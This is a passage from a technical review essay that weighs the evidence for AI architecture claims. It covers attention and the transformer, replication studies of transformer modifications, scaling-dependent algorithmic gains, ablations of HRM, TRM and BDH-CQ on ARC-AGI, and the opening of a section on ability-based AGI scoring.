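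The experiments also tested a narrower kind of memory than the word suggests. In 2014 the researchers reset the matrix before every new series, so the system kept nothing it had written there from one problem to the next. This is closer to a scratchpad than to the long-term storage for which Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-5 a score of zero. In 2016 the researchers did aim at lasting knowledge. They expected that a DNC with thousands or millions of rows could keep acquiring facts without changing its weights, but they had needed at most 512 rows and did not test this. The record therefore offers little support for the relevance claim.

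Herbert Jaeger, a computer scientist in Bremen, told IEEE Spectrum that the DNC was a "passing snapshot" in a rapid succession of new designs. He was right about the DNC itself, which never became a standard part of AI systems. But the idea of reading memory by similarity lasted much longer and is central to the transformer. Later modules, such as Google's Titans, again gave networks a memory they can rewrite as they read.

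## Attention: from an addition to translation systems to the core of the transformer

The Neural Turing Machine read its memory by similarity. In 2014 three other researchers added a mechanism of this kind, called attention, to a recurrent translation system to help it with long sentences. Three years later a team at Google built a new architecture, the transformer, around attention. The early experiments could not have shown how important attention would become, because they used small networks and tested little besides translation.

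### Attention in a recurrent translator

In a neural translator of that time, one recurrent network, the encoder, compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second, the decoder, produced the translation from that list word by word. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-length list was a bottleneck. Their encoder keeps a separate list for every source word. Before the decoder produces each word, a small network scores how well each source word matches the decoder's current state. The system turns these scores into weights and passes the weighted average of the lists to the decoder. The Neural Turing Machine averages the rows of its memory in the same way.

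When the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, where the order is reversed, it put most weight on "Area" first, then on "Economic", then on "European".

Bahdanau and colleagues trained translation systems with and without attention on the same English and French texts. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation.

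| Longest sentence in training | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

Without attention, translation quality fell steeply as sentences grew longer, but the translator with attention, trained on sentences of up to 50 words, showed no decline even beyond that length. This supports the attribution claim better than the averages do, because attention helped where it should if the bottleneck theory is right. The new encoder also read each sentence in both directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. But *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) soon reported a gain of 5.0 points from attention over systems that already used other known improvements.

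Even so, attention only made neural translation competitive. Moses, an older phrase-based system, scored 33.30 on the full test, while the best version with attention scored 28.45. The neural translator scored slightly higher only on sentences whose words were all in its vocabulary.

### Scaled dot-product attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention. In their transformer, each token (a word or part of a word) gathers information from the other tokens in the same text. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys and uses the results to average the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, and dₖ numbers in each key, the formula is:

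Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Bahdanau and colleagues also used softmax to convert scores into weights. Suppose the token "it" in "The cat slept because it was tired" has the query (2, 2, 0, 0). This example uses only three of the sentence's tokens. To compare a query with a key, the network multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. It then divides the sum by √dₖ, which is 2 here because dₖ = 4.

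| Token | Key | Product with the query | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.84 | (1, 0) |
| slept | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | (0, 1) |
| it | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The result for "it" is about (0.86, 0.14), so its new representation is mostly information about the cat. Without the division, "cat" would get a weight of 0.98. Vaswani and colleagues scaled the products down because longer keys produce larger products, which make the weights more uneven, and training can barely adjust very uneven weights.

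The base version of the transformer runs eight of these calculations, or heads, side by side in each layer, so that different heads can pick up different relationships. It adds a signal for each token's position because the formula ignores word order. After attention, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The model therefore needs more than attention. In each encoder layer of the base version, the feed-forward network has about 2.1 million weights and attention has about 1 million.

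A transformer's context window is the stretch of text whose tokens it can compare in this way at one time. The model compares every query with every key, so 1,000 tokens make a million pairs and 2,000 make four million. A model that generates text also has to store the keys and values of all the tokens so far. Developers limit the window because of these computing and memory demands. Text outside the window has no effect on the output unless someone puts it back in. The stored keys and values are not part of the weights, so processing a document does not change the model permanently.

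### The evidence in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks. They estimated the computation used in training from the training time and the speed of the processors. The table gives these estimates in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| System | English to German, BLEU | Computation | English to French, BLEU | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, recurrent with attention | 24.6 | 23 | 39.92 | 140 |
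| ConvS2S, convolutional | 25.16 | 9.6 | 40.46 | 150 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

The base transformer beat every earlier system on German with about a third of ConvS2S's computation, but it scored below both rivals on French, where only the big version set a record. That record is 41.8 in the abstract and the results table but 41.0 in the running text. The big version trained in three and a half days on eight processors.

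The researchers also varied the base model's parts, using a different German test on which it scored 25.8. The score fell to 24.9 with one head instead of eight, to 23.7 with two layers instead of six, and to 24.6 without dropout, a routine technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore mattered more than having several heads. These experiments helped to choose a good transformer, but they didn't test the claim in the paper's title, because no variant replaced attention with something else while keeping the rest.

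To test whether the transformer worked beyond translation, Vaswani and colleagues trained a small one to analyse the grammar of English sentences. With extra training data and very little tuning, it scored 92.7, against 93.3 for the best specialised system.

"Attention Is All You Need" reported better translations and faster training, and described plans to try the model on images, audio and video. It did not mention general intelligence. A careful reader could have accepted the effect claim, crediting the result to attention and the training techniques together, but had no evidence for a relevance claim. ConvS2S had also recently beaten the best recurrent translators, and convolutional translation did not lead to general-purpose language models. Treating a two-point gain in BLEU as evidence of progress toward general intelligence would have been the first-step fallacy, even though the transformer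 did lead to general-purpose language models.

The transformer's design and the gains from making it larger were better reasons to watch it than its scores. A recurrent network has to process a sentence in order, whereas a transformer can process all positions at once during training, and any two tokens are one step apart. A reader could have inferred that the transformer would be an inexpensive way to test whether more computation and text produced broader abilities, but translation scores could not show whether they did.

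### Whether changes to the transformer carry over

Researchers soon proposed dozens of improvements to the transformer, few of which came into general use. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 of them in a single codebase. Their baseline had 223 million parameters. They gave each variant the same training data and settings and roughly the same number of parameters or operations, with a few exceptions. They trained each variant on web text, then on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and separately tested it on translation. They also did five shorter runs of each variant to measure how much the results varied by chance.

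Most changes did not help. The table gives some examples. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. SuperGLUE is the set of language-understanding tasks.

| Variant | Loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.66 |
| SwiGLU, a different formula in the feed-forward network | 1.789 | 76.00 |
| Switch Transformer, about five times the parameters but similar computation | 1.758 | 75.38 |
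| Evolved Transformer, found by automated search | 1.863 | 73.67 |
| Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly | 2.053 | 70.13 |

Dehghani and colleagues had passed all 20 bAbI tasks with the Universal Transformer. Here it did worse than the baseline despite using nearly four times the computation. Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations of it, and none matched the baseline.

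Most of the changes that did help were small, added parameters or computation, or came from the codebase the team was using. The last group suggests that a gain can depend on unreported details of the software. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and the six who replied all confirmed that the versions were correct. The strongest objection is that the team used one set of training settings, chosen for the baseline, which may have handicapped the modified models. Narang and colleagues answered that a truly useful improvement should not need special settings. That is a reasonable requirement for an engineer who wants a safe upgrade, but some good components may not meet it.

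Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer proposals and models of 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. They tested 19 modifications (they report 20, but that count includes the unmodified baseline). After they corrected for the number of tests, only two modifications beat the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, by 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points on average over 12 tasks. One of the two failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds. Judging by loss alone would also have been misleading, because a variant called Sigmoid Attention had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but an average accuracy 16 points lower.

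Both studies show that architectural changes often fail to transfer as claimed. Each used one set of training settings throughout, and neither tested models larger than 3 billion parameters, so they could have missed a change that helps only in much larger models.

### Gains that grow with computation

The transformer itself seems to have been such a change. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which innovations were responsible. They measured each innovation's compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 80 units of computation to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10, the gain is 8.

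They first changed a small transformer's components one at a time, including its activation functions, normalisation, position signals and optimiser. Most of these changes gave a less than twofold gain. The product of all the separate gains, including that from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, was 21.7, but the measured total gain was 7.9. The interaction was therefore negative in ratio terms, and anyone who multiplied the published gains would have expected almost three times the measured total.

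Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted curves to the results.

| Where they compared the designs | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| At an easy target for the loss | 7.9, measured |
| At a harder target | 29, measured |
| At the computation typical of 2017 | about 77, extrapolated |
| At the computation typical of 2023 | 352, extrapolated for an early transformer |

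A little algebra shows why the gain can grow. Suppose that, above a minimum that no model can beat, the old design's loss falls with computation C as a × C^(−α) and the new design's as b × C^(−β). The new design matches the old one with C/f units of computation when a × C^(−α) = b × (C/f)^(−β), which gives:

f = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with C. For example, with α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, a gain of 2 in a small experiment becomes about 32 with a million times the computation.

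Gundlach and colleagues found different exponents for the LSTM and the transformer. Reversing four later improvements to the transformer hardly changed its exponent, so not every component brings gains that grow with scale. Their full reconstruction reaches a gain of 3,360 by 2023. It multiplies the 352 from the table by 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data, and by about 2.6 from improvements that do not depend on scale. On a logarithmic scale, the first two factors account for 88% of the total.

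The fitted curves start at about 10¹⁶ operations, and the 2023 figure extrapolates them to 1.3 × 10²², about a million times as many. When the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. They also acknowledged that nobody has put much effort into scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom had already shown how much tuning can improve an LSTM. The growth from 7.9 to 29 was measured, but 352 is only a rough estimate.

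### Attention, parallel training and computation

None of this proves that attention caused the transformer's success. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, suspected that the training techniques introduced with the transformer were partly responsible. They built a recurrent translator with several attention heads, normalisation and the transformer's other techniques. It scored 41.00 on French and 28.49 on German, while the big transformer, with about the same number of parameters, scored 40.73 and 27.94 in the same set-up. At this scale, a translator could therefore keep its recurrent networks and be just as good. Attention may still have been important, since the recurrent translator used it too.

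Researchers switched to the transformer anyway. According to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), virtually all systems in the main news-translation competition of 2018 used it. Speed is one likely reason. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the big transformer processed 50 examples a second on each processor, while the recurrent model processed 30. The recurrent model finished in a similar time only because it had twice as many processors.

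Parallel training cannot be the whole explanation, however. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, not hours, so doing many operations at once did not help the transformer in their comparison, yet its advantage still grew with more computation. Parallel training made it practical to use far more computation, and the transformer's steeper curve meant that the extra computation improved its performance more than it would have improved the LSTM's. More text and computation alone would not explain the gap either, because the LSTM did worse at any given amount of computation. But the two models differ in their whole architecture, including the feed-forward networks and normalisation, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to attention.

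One result from Narang and colleagues comes closer to isolating attention. They tested the random Synthesizer, a variant that removes the matching of queries and keys from self-attention, so the weights for combining tokens are the same whatever the words are. The variant scored 26.44 on translation, almost the same as the baseline's 26.62, but on SuperGLUE it scored 54.27 and the baseline scored 71.66. They tested this variant at only one size, with settings chosen for the baseline. Still, the result suggests that translation scores, on which the transformer's reputation was first built, could barely show what matching queries and keys contributed.

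### Models that replace most of their attention

Since 2025, several developers have replaced most attention layers with newer recurrent ones that, like attention but unlike an LSTM, can process a text in parallel during training. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only one layer in four uses full attention in Alibaba's Qwen3.5, or 15 of 60 in the largest version examined.

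The most informative comparison is *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). In Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, three quarters of the layers already used attention that covers only the last 4,096 tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* replaces those layers with recurrent ones and keeps full attention in the rest. Each recurrent layer updates a fixed-size table after every token. The table takes up about 1 megabyte, whereas a comparable full-attention layer needs 128 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens.

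The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% less training text. On a test of retrieving information from texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Merrill and colleagues present this as a gain of 14.1 points, but they had also changed the method for adapting the model to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the new layers account for about 6 points and the new method for the other 8. On texts of 4,000 tokens, the hybrid did slightly worse than Olmo 3.

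Models therefore do not need attention in every layer, but developers have had less success removing it completely. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) reports that purely recurrent models still trail transformers at retrieving details from long texts and at learning from examples in the context window. Their fixed-size table cannot hold everything, whereas attention can go back to the original tokens. The best mixture may depend on scale. In *Every Attention Matters* (2025), hybrids outperformed pure attention throughout, and a design with seven recurrent-style layers for each attention layer did well at high computing budgets.

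Theory gives some support to both sides. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve certain formal problems, related to running computer code, that neither kind of layer can solve alone, which is an interaction in the strict sense. But *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that even a huge number of linear-attention layers adds little to what a few full-attention layers can do. Both proofs concern particular formal problems, so neither settles how well a trained language model will perform.

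### Testing at more than one size

A small test can overstate or understate a component's value. One change that looked significant at 1.2 billion parameters could not be trained at 3 billion. In the other direction, an experimenter who compared the LSTM with the transformer only at the easy target would have measured a gain of 7.9 and had no reason to expect a gain of 29 at the harder one. The remedy for both errors is to measure the gain at several sizes and report how it changes. "It will work at scale" then becomes a prediction that the next larger experiment can refute. Without such a trend, that claim is a poor excuse for a weak result, since most of the changes that Narang, Zhao and their colleagues tested showed no sign of a hidden benefit.

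Scale-dependent gains also complicate forecasts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress in algorithms has mostly favoured large scales, and considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only with enough computation to exploit it. In that case, even if automated researchers suddenly produced much better algorithms, AI capabilities would not rise without limit until the hardware caught up. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limited computation would also make such algorithms harder to find, because they may look ordinary or even harmful in a small experiment.

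## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its ablations

Wang and colleagues named their small puzzle solver the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, after its slow and fast modules. Since its release in June 2025, several other groups have tested it by removing or replacing parts, so there is better evidence about HRM than about most new components. Most of that evidence suggests that HRM's performance comes from something other than the hierarchy.

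### What ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 test

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill, not how many skills it already has. Each task usually shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and every cell must be right. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the input has two small panels separated by a grey column, and the output marks the cells that are filled in both. The solver has to discover this rule from three examples.

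ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. The solver may have to work through several steps, apply a rule differently depending on the context, or treat shapes as symbols. People can still solve these tasks. Both versions show the solver examples of what to do, but in the games of ARC-AGI-3 the solver must find the goal itself.

For each version of ARC-AGI, ARC Prize publishes a training set and an evaluation set, and keeps a semi-private set offline to verify claims. It calibrated the public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-2 to be equally difficult, but not those of ARC-AGI-1.

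### How HRM solves a puzzle

1. The researchers split each task into single pairs of input and output. They make up to 1,000 variants of the task by rotating, flipping and shifting the grids and swapping colours.
2. Every variant gets an identifier. The network receives an input grid and this identifier, but none of the task's other examples.
3. The fast module updates its state twice, then the slow module updates its own state once, using the result. This happens twice, and the network reads off an answer from the slow state.
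4. In the outer loop, the network starts again from the states it has just reached and refines its answer. It can do this for up to 16 rounds. A halting signal, trained to predict whether the answer is already correct, can end the loop early during training.
5. The network solves all the variants of the test puzzle. The researchers reverse the rotations and colour swaps, count the answers and submit the two most common.

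With z_F for the fast state, z_S for the slow state and x for the input, step 3 is:

z_F ← f_F(z_F, z_S, x), at every step

z_S ← f_S(z_S, z_F), at every second step

Each module is a four-layer transformer. Each round makes six module updates, so 16 rounds pass the data through 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers.

HRM's training data include the example pairs of the evaluation tasks, but not the answers to their test puzzles. The network learns which rule belongs to which identifier, so it can't attempt a new task until it has been trained on that task's examples.

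Wang and colleagues gave HRM two modules that update at different speeds because the state of an ordinary recurrent network soon settles, after which further steps change almost nothing. Whenever the fast module settles, the slow module gives it a new context, so its state starts changing again.

They also relied on settling to make training cheap. Backpropagation would normally trace the error through every step, but they traced it only through the last update of each module. Suppose the state is a single number z that has settled at z = f(z, θ), where θ is a weight. The exact effect of the weight on the state is then:

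dz/dθ = (∂f/∂θ) / (1 − ∂f/∂z)

HRM's shortcut leaves out the denominator, so it gives 90% of the true value when ∂f/∂z is 0.1 and half when ∂f/∂z is 0.5. The formula doesn't apply if the state hasn't settled.

### Universal computation and the mouse brain

Wang and colleagues claimed an advance towards general-purpose reasoning and also progress "toward a foundational framework capable of Turing-complete universal computation". A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation if it has enough memory and time, but this is little indication of how well a trained network reasons. Wang and colleagues say the Universal Transformer is also Turing-complete, and it did worse than an ordinary transformer in the tests by Narang and colleagues.

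Wang and colleagues supported the hierarchy with a comparison to the mouse brain. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity varies in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along those directions, the ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ², which gives 4 for equal variation in four directions and about 1 if nearly all the variation is in one. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, a factor of three. The corresponding factor between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. In an untrained HRM, the ratio was about 41 for both modules. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence is only correlational. Testing whether the hierarchy helps to solve puzzles required removing it.

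### ARC Prize's ablations

ARC Prize tested HRM in August 2025, after posts about the model had drawn over four million views on X. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first checks the score. The claimed result was 41% on the public evaluation set (40.3% in the paper). HRM scored 32% on the 100 tasks of the semi-private set, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model. The drop was on the high side of normal variation, but an overfitted model might have fallen to 10% or less. The claimed effect therefore holds, but it is smaller. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

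ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the outer loop, the identifiers, the variants and the voting. The transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM. The outer loop mattered far more, as a single refinement raised the score by 13 points and going from one round to eight doubled it.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, gives more exact figures from this analysis. ARC Prize found HRM and the transformer on a par without refinement, so the results nearly fill a factorial table:

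| | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | about 19% | 35.7% |
| HRM's two modules | about 19% | 39.0% |

Refinement adds about 17 points to the transformer, while the two modules add nothing by themselves and about 3 points with refinement. This probably also explains the doubled score that Wang and colleagues reported, since they changed more than the modules.

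HRM used more computation than the transformer it was compared with, and ARC Prize didn't tune the transformer's settings. Both differences favoured HRM, so a fairer test would more likely shrink the hierarchy's 3-to-5-point advantage than enlarge it.

Refinement mattered mainly during training. A network trained with 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one round. The halting signal added at most a few points over always running 16 rounds. Using 300 variants per task worked almost as well as using 1,000.

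ARC Prize's last main experiment tested how much HRM learns from other tasks. The original training data came from 400 public training tasks, 160 tasks from the related ConceptARC collection, and the 400 evaluation tasks. When trained only on the examples from the evaluation tasks, HRM still scored 31%. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance came from learning those specific tasks, and that transfer between tasks had limited benefits.

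That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, because training on some of the 400 evaluation tasks could still have improved results on others. The strongest test would train a separate network on each task. ARC Prize did not have time to run it, but guessed that the result would be close to the 21% that Isaac Liao and Albert Gu achieved with a different method that learns each task from scratch. If so, about half of the 41% would come from training on other tasks.

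### Replies from HRM's authors

Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that showing the network a task's examples directly, instead of using identifiers, would be a complex engineering challenge. They said that earlier versions that did this had worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but that identifiers had done much better on ARC, which has few examples. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison. Their reply gives a practical reason for using identifiers but does not address the finding about the hierarchy.

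The HRM team's later work could in principle answer that question. *HRM-Text* (2026) applies a hierarchical recurrent design to language and presents the result as proof that a model can perform competitively with less computation and text than usual. This tests whether the design transfers to a very different task. But the team developed the architecture together with a new training objective, so we can't tell from the overall result how much the hierarchy contributed.

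### Removing the slow module

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models: Perspectives and Misconceptions* (2025), Ge, Liao and Poggio, who were not on the HRM team, removed the slow module and doubled the fast one from four layers to eight. The new network solved difficult Sudokus about as well as the original. This agrees with ARC Prize's result on a different kind of puzzle.

Ge and colleagues disagreed with ARC Prize about halting. HRM's published code uses the halting signal in training but almost always runs the full 16 rounds in testing. When they let the network decide when to stop in testing too, its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, rose from 55% to over 90%. They suggested that extra rounds had been spoiling correct answers. But Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, observed that on these hard puzzles HRM keeps a correct answer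 once it has found one. If that is right, something else must explain the increase. Ge and colleagues had no results on ARC yet, so the disagreement may partly reflect the difference between Sudoku and ARC.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau, of Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, criticized the HRM paper for lacking an ablation table and relying too much on biology. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network. It keeps two states, which Jolicoeur-Martineau describes without any hierarchy as the current answer and the working that led to it. With 7 million parameters, a quarter as many as HRM, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the TRM paper won first place in the 2025 paper award.

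The ablations used Sudoku-Extreme:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Fewer steps per round, as in HRM | 73.7% |
| A single state | 71.9% |
| HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

The biggest loss comes from the shortcut that leaves out the denominator. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM applies it after only four updates, when the state is unlikely to have settled. TRM avoids the shortcut by tracing the error through a full cycle of updates. Restoring HRM's features to TRM one at a time lowers the score by 5, 14 and 31 points, which adds up to 50, although the gap between TRM and HRM is only 32. As with the indispensable components discussed earlier, these losses overlap, so they can't be treated as each feature's share of the improvement.

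The 15 points lost with a single state seem to support a division of labour between a fast and a slow state. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, argue that the slow state mainly prevents overfitting. In their runs, a plain network with one state got over 99% of its training puzzles right but only 52 to 57% of the test puzzles. Their alternative has one state s, each number of which follows a moving average with its own rate a:

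s ← (1 − a) × s + a × (the network's new output)

A number with a = 1 is replaced by the latest output, while one with a = 1/49 changes slowly. The network reads its answer from the slower half of the numbers. With the same data, parameters and computation as a carefully tuned TRM, this version scored 3.8 points higher on Sudoku-Extreme and the same on mazes. It also beat TRM's published ARC scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2, though that comparison was less controlled.

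These results are best read as evidence that HRM's separate modules are unnecessary, but that an answer that changes slowly can help. Wang and colleagues were therefore partly right about the two speeds, though a network can work at two speeds without a planner that directs a worker.

### Voting and identifiers in TRM

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined the trained TRM that ARC Prize had used for verification. The model scored 29.25% when it solved each puzzle once and 40.00% with 1,000 variants and a vote, a gain of 10.75 points. Voting helps when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a network gives the right answer for 30% of the variants and spreads the other 70% over dozens of different wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote.

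They also gave the network a blank or random identifier instead of the correct one, and its score fell to zero. This is unsurprising because TRM gets no examples of the task at test time, so only the identifier indicates which rule to apply. A person given only the input grid would fail too. But the result does confirm that the network can't work out a new task's rule at test time, which is a serious limitation on a test of how efficiently systems learn new tasks.

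The network reached 38.25% after the first of its four recursion steps and 40.50% after all four. As with HRM, repeated processing seems to matter more for training the network than for running it. Roye-Azar and colleagues limited their conclusions to this network, which used four steps, while TRM's strongest version used six.

### Is HRM guessing?

Ren and Liu examined the inner workings of HRM using Sudokus and mazes. HRM could solve extremely hard Sudokus and yet fail on one with a single empty cell. On such easy puzzles it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. It had trained only on hard puzzles, so it had little practice in leaving an almost finished grid alone. When Ren and Liu added partly solved puzzles to the training data, these failures disappeared.

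They also found that the error, averaged over many puzzles, falls smoothly from round to round, as if HRM were refining its answers. On a single puzzle, it usually stays level for many rounds and then drops to zero almost at once. The average hides this pattern, which is the problem with averaging that Newell described. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports steady improvement over 16 rounds, for HRM and for looped transformers without its hierarchy, while a plain transformer doesn't improve.

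On the level stretches, HRM's state often sits near a false solution, where any small change would increase the number of broken Sudoku rules. Ren and Liu concluded that HRM is "guessing" instead of "reasoning", and gave it more guesses. They swapped the digits of a puzzle to create equivalent ones, used ten versions of the network saved at different points in training, and took a vote. They tested every combination of these two methods and the easier training data:

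| | Neither | Ten saved versions | Swapped digits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 55.0% | 64.2% | 73.2% | 85.4% |
| With easier puzzles added | 59.9% | 79.3% | 78.4% | 96.9% |

Because the experiment tested every combination of the three changes, the 41.9-point gain can be divided exactly among them using Shapley values. Swapped digits account for 18.55 points, the saved versions for 14.50 and the easier puzzles for 8.85. The easier puzzles add 4.9 points alone but 11.5 when combined with the other two. Swapped digits and saved versions both give the model extra attempts, which account for nearly four fifths of the gain and take up to about a hundred times as much computation per puzzle.

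"Guessing" is too strong a word for these findings. A good conventional solver backtracks 22 times on average on a Sudoku-Extreme puzzle, and no system could solve over half of these puzzles by luck. Voting over several attempts also improves language models that write out their reasoning, so a benefit from voting can't show that a system doesn't reason. The sudden jumps and false solutions are better evidence, because they contradict the idea of a slow planner that steadily guides the search.

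### Pathway's BDH models

The company Pathway also presents a brain-inspired design as an alternative to the transformer. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) introduced the architecture (BDH) as a "missing link" between transformers and models of the brain. In August 2026, Engdahl and colleagues described BDH-CQ, a puzzle solver with 150 million parameters built on BDH.

BDH-CQ does what HRM and TRM cannot. It reads a task's examples one after another and updates a memory S, then works on the test input in a separate workspace H:

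S ← U(S, next example), once for each example

H ← F(H, S), repeated several times

Its weights don't change while it does this, and it needs no task identifier. Pathway also kept the evaluation tasks' examples out of the training data. BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, or 29.5%. This score is lower than HRM's, but the setup is closer to the one Chollet had in mind.

Pathway's main claim was that BDH-CQ cost only $0.00070 per task. ARC Prize had paid $1.48 per task for HRM, though that included training. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 34.2% on its low setting and, after a price cut, cost about 11 times as much as BDH-CQ. But elsewhere the paper reports that BDH-CQ's standard setting solves the same 118 tasks at $0.00265 each. At that price, Luna would cost about three times as much.

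Two auditors, from Bielik AI and New York University, reproduced the 29.5% without access to the weights. The paper calls their audit independent, but both auditors co-wrote the paper. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* quotes Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer who did not co-write the paper, as saying he had replicated the result himself. These checks support the effect claim on the public set. A score on ARC Prize's semi-private set, where HRM's score fell by nine points, would be stronger evidence.

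BDH-CQ also solved 59% of the tasks in ConceptARC, but Pathway had included ConceptARC in the training data. The puzzles that Engdahl and colleagues generated after training are more informative. BDH-CQ extended lines to the edge of the grid without a mistake, even over longer distances than in the examples. It sorted up to five bars by height almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got only 1 of 24 grids right. In a rerun with eight bars, it got 0 of 24 right when the examples all had fewer bars, and 13 of 24 when one example also had eight. The memory evidently captures something from the examples, but often not the general rule.

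Kaiser drew a larger conclusion, that architecture and not just scale "can drive the next leap in AI reasoning". Replicating a score can't support this. The closest thing to an ablation in the paper varies how much the network computes before it answers, and the score rises from 21% on the low setting to 27% on medium and 29.5% on high. In another comparison, the standard setting and one at a third of the cost differed by seven tasks, which could be chance. Neither experiment replaces the memory, the workspace or the BDH layers with anything else. Much of the score may come from the training data, which include several large collections of generated puzzles, or from the software that proposes and ranks answers.

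The obvious baseline for BDH-CQ is a transformer of the same size, trained on the same puzzles and placed in the same loop, like the one that came within 5 points of HRM. Outsiders could test HRM this way because Wang and colleagues had published their code. Pathway keeps BDH-CQ's dimensions, update rules and training recipe secret, so for now only Pathway can run the same test on BDH-CQ.

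## Scoring general intelligence ability by ability

ARC-AGI tests one kind of reasoning, so even a well-replicated score for HRM or BDH-CQ leaves most of general intelligence untested. Some researchers therefore propose to measure progress as a profile of separate scores for memory, reasoning, perception and so on. A better memory would appear in the memory score, and readers could see which other abilities it left unchanged. But anyone who wants a single number has to choose a formula for combining the scores, and the same improvement in memory can add either 10 or 61 points to the total, depending on the formula.

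### Ten domains from the psychology of intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues took the abilities they score from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory using factor analysis, which groups tests that the same people tend to do well on. If people who remember long lists of digits also remember long lists of words, but are no better than others at judging musical pitch, an analyst infers one ability behind the two memory tests and another behind the music test. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests now follow it.

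Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
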